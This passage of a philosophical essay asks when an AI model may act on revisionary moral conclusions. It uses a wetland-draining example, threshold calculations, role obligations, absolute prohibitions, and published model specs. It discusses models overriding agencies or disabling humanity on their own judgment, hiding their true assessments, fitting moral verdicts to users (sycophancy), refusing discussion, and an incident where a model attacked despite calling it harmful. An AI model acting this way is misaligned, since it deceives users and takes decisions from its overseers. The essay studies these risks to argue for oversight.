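Developers could avoid all of these risks by training models not to discuss revisionary arguments, but that would also influence people. Among the California students who discussed the case against eating meat, the share of larger food purchases containing meat fell by seven percentage points. If conversations with a model had the same effect, refusing to have them would mean that about 70,000 more of every million such purchases by people who had asked would contain meat. If eating meat is gravely wrong, these refusals would do a great deal of harm.

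Silence also has a downside if the revisionary argument is mistaken. Someone who reads the wetland argument elsewhere and asks a model about it may badly need to hear the objections, and a refusal leaves them with only the argument.

Refusing to discuss an argument is less drastic than the suppression Mill attacked, since people can still read books or ask a friend. But the difference shrinks as more people rely on the same few models. Hackenburg and colleagues, writing about the contests with debaters, note that the companies supplying the most persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company that stops a popular model from discussing *Animal Liberation* affects everyone who uses the model, many more people than a bookseller affects by refusing to stock the book.

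A cautious moral outlook can also influence users. In Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, the chatbot that reasoned from moral rules seems to have made people less willing to support almost every new policy they considered. A developer who chose such an outlook to keep a model from acting rashly might also make its users more resistant to reform.

Declining to give moral advice is easier to defend. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* suggests that developers could train chatbots to decline such requests, so that users wouldn't feel pressure from the model's verdict. A model could decline to say whether a student should give up meat and still explain the arguments on both sides. It could even withhold its opinion of those arguments, as some teachers do, provided it told the student it was doing so.

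It is worse for a model to hide its assessment. Suppose a model gives the wetland argument a 60 percent chance of being right but tells people that philosophers have refuted it, in case people act on it. This manipulates them in Simon's sense, even though it is meant to protect the marshes. It also keeps them from finding a mistake in the model's reasoning, since they don't know its real assessment. If they discovered the deception, they would have reason to doubt the model's other answers, including its sound objections to bad arguments.

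The formula for advice gives a rough estimate of what is lost when a model says nothing. Suppose, as before, that an agency acts on a good argument half the time and on a bad one a tenth of the time. If the wetland argument has a 60 percent chance of being right, explaining it gains 3 units on average and loses 0.8, so a model that says nothing forgoes a net 2.2 units per marsh. If the agency can't tell good arguments from bad and acts on half of each, explaining it gains 3 units and loses 4, so it is better for the model to say nothing.

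Mill's mob is an extreme case of an audience that can't or won't check what it hears. A model might reasonably refuse to argue for draining to a contractor who is standing at the sluice at midnight and wants to be told to open it. If the same contractor asks again the next morning with the agency's ecologist in the room, the model should explain the argument and say how likely it thinks the argument is to be right.

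## Whether one system can reason freely and act conservatively

One policy for AI lets a model follow arguments wherever they lead and requires it to report its conclusions honestly. The model may act on a revisionary conclusion only if its confidence meets a higher standard or someone with the authority to decide approves.

The policy keeps the benefits of open inquiry without risking 1,000 marshes. But it requires one system to reach revisionary conclusions without acting on them, which may be irrational, and which current models may not do reliably.

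### A judge who disagrees with the law

Kant's army officer separates reasoning from action by obeying orders on duty and criticising them in print. Judges do this more visibly because they have to publish their reasons. In 2004, Paul Cassell, a federal judge in Utah, had to sentence Weldon Angelos, a young man who had sold marijuana while carrying a gun. Federal law set a minimum of 55 years for the gun charges. Cassell imposed the sentence, but in his written opinion he called it "unjust, cruel, and even irrational" and asked the president to shorten it and Congress to change the law. Angelos left prison in 2016, and in 2018 Congress changed the rule that had made his sentence so long.

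Many people would have agreed with Cassell, so his conclusion was hardly revisionary, but he kept his moral reasoning separate from his actions as the policy requires. The usual defence of this separation is that if judges followed their own consciences, a sentence would depend on which judge heard the case, and voters could do little about it. Cassell's opinion also went to people who had the power to change the outcome.

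A model that works for 1,000 agencies has at least as much reason to leave such decisions to others. The comparison is imperfect because Cassell chose to become a judge and could resign, as he did in 2007 to return to teaching. A model doesn't choose its job, and if it stopped working for all 1,000 agencies at once, that would itself be a drastic act.

### The charge of weak will

According to the coherence objection, a system that reasons freely but acts conservatively must be either weak-willed or insincere, and it is a hypocrite if it also preaches its conclusions to others. Someone who decides that they ought to stop drinking and then pours another glass seems to fail by their own standards, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. A model that concludes it ought to drain a marsh and then leaves it alone seems to fail in much the same way. R. M. Hare held in *The Language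 of Morals* (1952) that a person who sincerely accepts that they ought to do something now, and can do it, will do it. On Hare's view, the model doesn't really mean what it says.

The objection does not apply to most of the cases so far, because a model whose confidence is below the action threshold has not concluded that it ought to drain anything.

A real conflict arises only when the model's own calculation favours draining. Suppose the model is 80 percent confident that it should drain the single marsh, and that draining does 10 units of good if it is right and 20 units of harm if it is wrong. On average, draining would gain 8 units and lose 4, for a net gain of 4. If the developers require 90 percent confidence, the model must leave the marsh alone and give up that average gain.

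Even here, the model isn't obviously weak-willed. Richard Holton argued in *Intention and Weakness of Will* (1999) that weakness of will is giving up a resolution too easily. Someone who has resolved not to drink at a party, and then thinks of an ingenious reason why one glass would be fine, shows a strong will by refusing the glass. A threshold for acting that developers set in advance can work like such a resolution, because it is meant for the moment when an argument seems compelling. This helps only if the resolution was sensible.

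Coherence between moral reasoning and action can also be worse than incoherence. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck decides that he has a duty to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. Acting coherently would have meant sending Jim back. Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) discusses the case as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. The example is also a problem for cautious developers, because Huck's bad conclusion was the conventional one, and a rule of deferring to common opinion would have required him to act on it.

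Hypocrisy requires pretence or a double standard. A model that tells a canteen manager there is a strong case against buying chicken, and then places the order as instructed, isn't pretending. It would be hypocritical if it blamed the manager for eating the chicken. It could even advise the owner of one marsh to do what it won't do itself, as long as it explained that the owner, unlike the model, isn't acting for 1,000 agencies.

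### What a role can justify

A role obligation is a duty that comes with a position. A football referee may think the losing team deserved to win, but must not award it a goal for that reason. Similarly, a model can judge that draining would be the best thing for the marsh and also that the decision belongs to the agency. It can then coherently conclude that, overall, it ought to report its view and leave the marsh alone.

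Role obligations raise the confidence needed to act. Suppose overriding the agency does K units of damage to its ability to run its own affairs, whether or not the model is right about frogs. Draining without permission is then worthwhile only if pB − (1 − p)H is greater than K. With B = 10, H = 20 and K = 4, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.8. If K is 10 or more, no degree of confidence is enough. The policy mentions authorisation as well as a bar because the agency's permission removes K, while more evidence about frogs would not.

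The reply fails when the role itself is bad enough. Joseph Story, who taught law at Harvard while serving on the US Supreme Court, had condemned the slave trade from the bench. But in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), he wrote the opinion that overturned the conviction of a slave catcher who had taken Margaret Morgan and her children out of Pennsylvania. Story thought the Constitution required this ruling, but few people today would accept that as a sufficient excuse.

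Robert Cover, who studied such judges in *Justice Accused* (1975), argued that they tended to understate how much choice the law left them. A model could do the same by saying it has no authority over the menus when it could have told the school about the argument, asked for a review, or declined to place the order.

A role also gives no guidance on matters the instructions don't settle. If the agency tells the model to lower the water whenever the model thinks best, leaving the marsh alone no longer follows from respecting the agency's decision. And the agency's human employees have the same role obligations, so those obligations can't show that AI needs a stricter standard than people in the same job.

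### Doubt about one's own reasoning

A pilot flying at high altitude calculates that there is enough fuel to reach a distant airport, then learns that the cabin may be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed, so the pilot should trust the calculation less, even without finding an error in it.

Developers have similar reasons to doubt an AI system. D'Alessandro (2024) points out in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that people can be no more confident that a system is morally aligned than that four conditions all hold: the moral rules are correct, training instilled them, the system applies them properly, and it makes good approximations when it can't apply them directly. If each condition had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 66 percent.

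To see what this does to the bar, let T be the action threshold, and let f be the chance that the model's reasoning about a question is worthless, so that its answer is no better than a coin toss. If the model reports a confidence of x without allowing for this, the real probability that it is right is (1 − f)x + f/2. It should act only if that exceeds T, so it needs

x > (T − f/2)/(1 − f)

| Chance that the reasoning is worthless (f) | Confidence needed for one marsh (T = 0.67) | Confidence needed for 1,000 marshes (T = 0.92) |
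|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.71 | No confidence is enough |

The same doubt about the model's reasoning hardly affects the decision about a single marsh, but it rules out acting on all 1,000. If the chance that the reasoning is worthless is above one in six, acting on all of them is unjustified even if the model is completely certain of its conclusion. This is a better argument for a high bar than the charge that the model is timid, and it shows why the bar should rise further above the ordinary threshold as the stakes increase.

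A model could in principle make this correction itself. Developers may prefer to set the bar themselves, because whatever has gone wrong with the model's reasoning may also have affected its estimate of its own reliability, as happens with the pilot. But they should rely on one correction or the other, because raising the bar after the model has already lowered its reported confidence to allow for its own mistakes counts the same doubt twice.

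Doubt of this kind can also favour change. Suppose a model gives the case against buying chicken a 5 percent chance of being right, and stopping would be justified at anything above 10 percent. If there is a one-in-five chance that its reasoning is worthless, the corrected figure is 14 percent, and it should stop buying chicken. This calculation assumes that when the reasoning is worthless, the case has a 50 percent chance of being right. If revisionary arguments are usually wrong, that chance should be well below 50 percent, which lowers the 14 percent figure and raises the bar for draining.

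Doubt about the model's judgment should also shrink as evidence of its reliability grows, and any stricter standard based on that doubt has to loosen too. A standard based on a role can still bind someone whose judgment is excellent.

### Whether models' judgments are steady

All of this assumes that a model has a fairly definite opinion to compare with a threshold. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested this in 48,000 simulated conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and two versions of Gemini. They covered 200 dilemmas, half of them everyday human problems and half higher-risk situations that an AI agent might face. A simulated user described a dilemma, gave one reason for an action and one against, and asked what to do. The researchers then varied details that shouldn't affect the answer.

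Irrelevant remarks about the weather had little effect on the models' verdicts. But swapping the order of the two reasons changed the verdict in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model, and spreading the reasons over several messages changed it in 10 to 24 percent. When the user said which option they preferred, the models moved towards it by up to 6.5 percent on average. They also adjusted their justifications to fit, which Tennant and colleagues call moral deliberative sycophancy.

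The dilemmas were ones on which reasonable people disagree, so models are probably steadier on easier questions. But revisionary conclusions involve hard questions. A model might find the grounds for draining sufficient if the agency's ecologist mentions the objection first, and insufficient if the ecologist mentions it last. A model whose justification changes with the listener will also struggle to report its conclusions honestly, because it may give two agencies different reasons without believing either.

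Developers could easily ask a model the same question with the options in both orders and let it act only if its answers match. This is a reasonable safeguard, but they could come to rely on it too much. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic literature. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, compared every pair in both orders, and received a reward for writing the arguments it judged better.

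| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was steadier and more decisive, but no better at judging. Nearly half the time, it still sided with whichever party to the conflict was narrating, and it did slightly worse on the fables, the only test with clearly correct answers. Giving the untrained model four well-chosen examples made it even steadier than the trained one, with only 2.1 percent of verdicts changing, but it then accepted the user's framing 29 percent of the time. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may respond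 differently. Even so, a developer who accepts weaker grounds for action from models that answer consistently might only be rewarding apparent confidence.

### Whether conduct matches judgment

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices match the reasons they give. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Other AI models classified the more than 600 responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through respect for law and social order at Stage 4, to abstract principles at Stages 5 and 6.

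About 86 percent of the responses fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20 percent for people. The stated reasons and the chosen actions mostly went together, with a statistical association of 0.61, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to argue from high principle and then choose an action that fit Stage 3 or 4. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling and treat it as a logical failure.

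A gap between a model's moral reasoning and its actions may reflect principled restraint rather than empty talk. Judge Cassell condemned a prison sentence as unjust and then applied the law. On Kohlberg's scale, that looks like Stage 5 or 6 reasoning followed by a Stage 4 choice. A model that reasoned freely but acted conservatively by policy could get the same score. To tell restraint from empty talk, researchers would need to know whether the model gave a reason for the gap and whether it gave the same reason in similar cases. The "actions" in this study were also only answers to hypothetical questions.

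The policy has to prevent conduct that is less cautious than the model's judgment. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a case found by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a model carried out an attack even though it often called the attack harmful when asked separately. If a model can recognise a harm and still cause it, honest reports of its moral views are a poor guide to what it will do, and something besides its own judgment is needed to enforce the bar.

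### Absolute prohibitions

The simplest such device is a rule with no exceptions. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes training AI systems never to do certain things, such as killing large numbers of people, however much good they expect it to do. Suppose there is one chance in a million that people would want some mass killing if they understood everything, and one chance in 100 that a system has gone wrong in a way that makes it want the killing. If the system does want it, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 that it has gone wrong, so a prohibition loses almost nothing. The case for prohibiting a system from draining a marsh is much weaker, since draining it might well be right.

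Prohibiting an action leaves a system free to think about whether the action would be good. Barrington imagines that the resources that keep 100 humans happy could instead support a million other beings, each ten times happier. Developers could stop a system from replacing humanity by training it to believe that humans are worth more than any number of such beings. But if that is false, an intelligent system may find evidence against it or draw further false conclusions from it. For example, it might decide that human DNA makes people valuable and replace everyone with unconscious creatures that carry it. A system with an absolute prohibition on replacing humanity can believe that the other beings would be better and still refuse to make the exchange.

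One design has two parts. A planner looks for the best available action but can affect the world only through the second part, which vetoes actions that are too risky. Another design changes the training reward. If a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50 percent chance of killing the patient, developers would penalise the system for prescribing it even when the patient recovers.

Risk is the main difficulty. Almost any act has a tiny chance of killing someone, so a rule against every such chance would forbid almost everything. Barrington proposes estimating how much wrongdoing an act can be expected to involve, rounding that to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount, and letting ordinary advantages and disadvantages decide between acts that come out equal. Suppose a model has a duty not to wipe out a species, and rounds to the nearest 0.1. If draining a marsh has a 2 percent chance of wiping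 out a species of frog, the expected wrongdoing rounds to zero, and the model may drain the marsh if the benefits are large enough. It may not do so if the chance is 10 percent, because the expected wrongdoing is then 0.1.

If 1,000 agencies each drain a marsh that has its own rare species, and each takes a 2 percent risk of wiping that species out, about 20 species will disappear even though every decision passed the test. Barrington notices the same problem when a single agent splits one forbidden risk into many small ones, and suggests that the agent round more finely once it has already taken some risk. Copies of a model would each have to include the risks that other copies had taken, which again requires them to keep a shared count.

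Rounding small risks to zero could also discourage a system from gathering information. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but save many other people. Otherwise it will only frighten her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill, so he couldn't shoot if he knew the chamber was loaded, and he would have no reason to shoot if he knew it was empty. But because he doesn't know, the 1 percent risk rounds to zero and he ought to pull the trigger. Barrington thinks this is acceptable for someone who believes in absolute duties. Still, it suggests that a system that rounds this way could have a reason not to look in the chamber, since finding it loaded would stop the system from saving anyone. A land-management model like this might put off surveying for rare frogs, even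 though a cautious agency would want the survey.

### Cautious principles and justified exceptions

Developers might try to get the same protection by giving a system a cautious moral theory. D'Alessandro argues that deontology isn't especially safe, even though many versions of it include strong rules against harming people. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit. If harm counts three times as much and a typical life contains twice as much pleasure as pain, then a typical life isn't worth starting and having children is wrong.

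A system that accepted this might merely decline to help anyone start a family. But it might also expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to settle other planets and create vast numbers of new lives. If it also accepted the cautious-sounding principle that it should minimise its own future wrongdoing, it could decide to disable everyone alive now to avoid helping to create 10^23 or more new beings. As D'Alessandro observes, most people whose favourite theory implied this would take it as evidence against the theory, but nobody can count on an AI system to do the same. The wetland argument similarly moves from concern about suffering to the conclusion that fewer animals should exist.

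D'Alessandro therefore thinks safety should come before moral alignment when catastrophic harm is possible. One reason is that there may be no objective moral truths for a system to find, while people's interest in surviving is certain. Another comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought humans would be right to resist wise and benevolent aliens who had concluded that the universe would be better without humans. These reasons support a very high bar for acts that threaten humanity, but they offer little guidance about frogs.

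D'Alessandro also doubts that developers can make any moral theory safe just by adding prohibitions to it. If a system is forbidden to do anything with more than a certain chance of serious harm, it has no basis for choosing when all its options exceed that limit, even if one would kill 1,000 people and another would kill everyone. Barrington's rounding handles that case, because the expected wrongdoing of killing everyone is so much greater. But no theory of absolute duties under risk is yet widely accepted among philosophers, and a developer would still have to choose which acts to prohibit and how coarsely to round.

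Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, in *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, suggest a looser standard. They treat consistency as desirable but allow a model to depart from it for a recognisable moral or contextual reason that the model states openly. This standard fits the policy well, because a model could defend the wetland conclusion to a student and still help an agency restore a marsh, provided it could explain the difference.

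The weakness of allowing justified exceptions is that a fluent model can justify almost anything. Tennant and colleagues found that models fit their justifications to the user's opinion, so a model's stated reason may have had nothing to do with its decision. Allowing justified exceptions is still sensible for what a model says, because a bad excuse there does limited damage. For acts that would wipe out a species, a fixed rule is safer, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

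### What developers have published

OpenAI and Microsoft published new rules for their models in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models was not consulted, so this comparison excludes it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, comes fairly close to the policy. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an earlier version endorsed people's freedom to explore and debate ideas with a model, along with precautions against facilitating harm. The version of October 29, 2026 gives models somewhat more room for judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to handle situations their instructions don't cover "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

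OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Models should also be truthful about their uncertainty. Under a new principle, they should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026).

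The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new version of the Spec is much like the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Revisionary conclusions are difficult cases. Suppose an agency tells its model to manage a marsh humanely. The model might reason that the most humane marsh is one where fewer frogs starve, and lower the water, believing that this is what the agency wants. Being faithful to human intent protects against this mistake only if the model considers whether the agency meant that.

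Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts even more weight on control. Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The code's guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", and Microsoft wants systems that stay under human control and don't act on their own, according to *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). A model must fail at a task if it can't finish it within the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026).

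Human control is a good safeguard against a model that would drain marshes without being asked, but it doesn't help the chickens in the canteen case, where the humans in control may be the ones making the mistake.

### How to lower the bar

Developers who set a high standard should also decide in advance what would justify lowering it. Otherwise, a temporary precaution could become permanent because nobody had a reason to revisit it. The most relevant factors seem to be how many decisions depend on the conclusion, how easily people could reverse those decisions, how the model has performed in tests, and whether the people with authority have agreed.

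| | One-hectare trial | All 1,000 agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One plot | Every marsh, on the same moral premise |
| Reversibility | A gate restores the water within a day, and no rare species lives there | Too few healthy marshes would remain for restocking |
| Test record | A short one will do, because a mistake is affordable | A long one, on problems the developers did not train for |
| Consent | One agency, advised by its own ecologist | 1,000 agencies that have each judged for themselves |

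Suppose lowering the water on one hectare does 1 unit of good if the conclusion is right and 1 unit of harm if it is wrong, and the agency learns something worth 0.5 units either way. If p is the probability that the conclusion is right, the trial is worthwhile when p + 0.5 is greater than 1 − p, so the threshold is 0.25. Even with a one-in-five chance that the model's reasoning is worthless, a reported confidence of 19 percent would be enough. A model could still reasonably propose the trial if it judged the wetland argument probably wrong, as long as it told the agency about that judgment.

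For all 1,000 agencies, the threshold is 0.92. No level of confidence can meet it unless the chance that the model's reasoning is worthless is well below one in six, so the model's test record becomes critical. Moral questions have no answer key, but philosophers could plant a subtle flaw in each of a set of revisionary arguments and count how often the model endorses the conclusion anyway. If it misses at least 5 percent of such flaws, it has less than a 5 percent chance of catching all of them in 60 independent tests. A perfect score would therefore be decent evidence that it misses fewer than 5 percent, at least of the flaws that philosophers know how to plant. Developers would have to keep the tests out of training, or the model might learn to pass them without reasoning any better, as the Gemma model learned to be consistent. Bentham's Bulldog similarly makes success in small decisions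 a condition for handing AIs large ones.

Consent removes the objection that the model is making someone else's decision. It can also reduce the decision's reach. If 400 agencies consider the argument, get independent advice and agree, the region can't lose more than half its marshes, and the threshold for those 400 is 0.5. If all 1,000 agree, the threshold stays at 0.92, because agreement doesn't restock a marsh. An agency also can't consent for the frogs, or for neighbours downstream whose wells may run dry.

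A model could therefore start with the hectare, go on to ten marshes, and, if enough agencies agreed, expand to 500 and stop there. To lower the water in the remaining 500, it would again need more confidence, above 95 percent, because doing so would gain another 500 units if the conclusion is right and lose 10,500 if it is wrong. The trials, however, would have tested only the factual premise.
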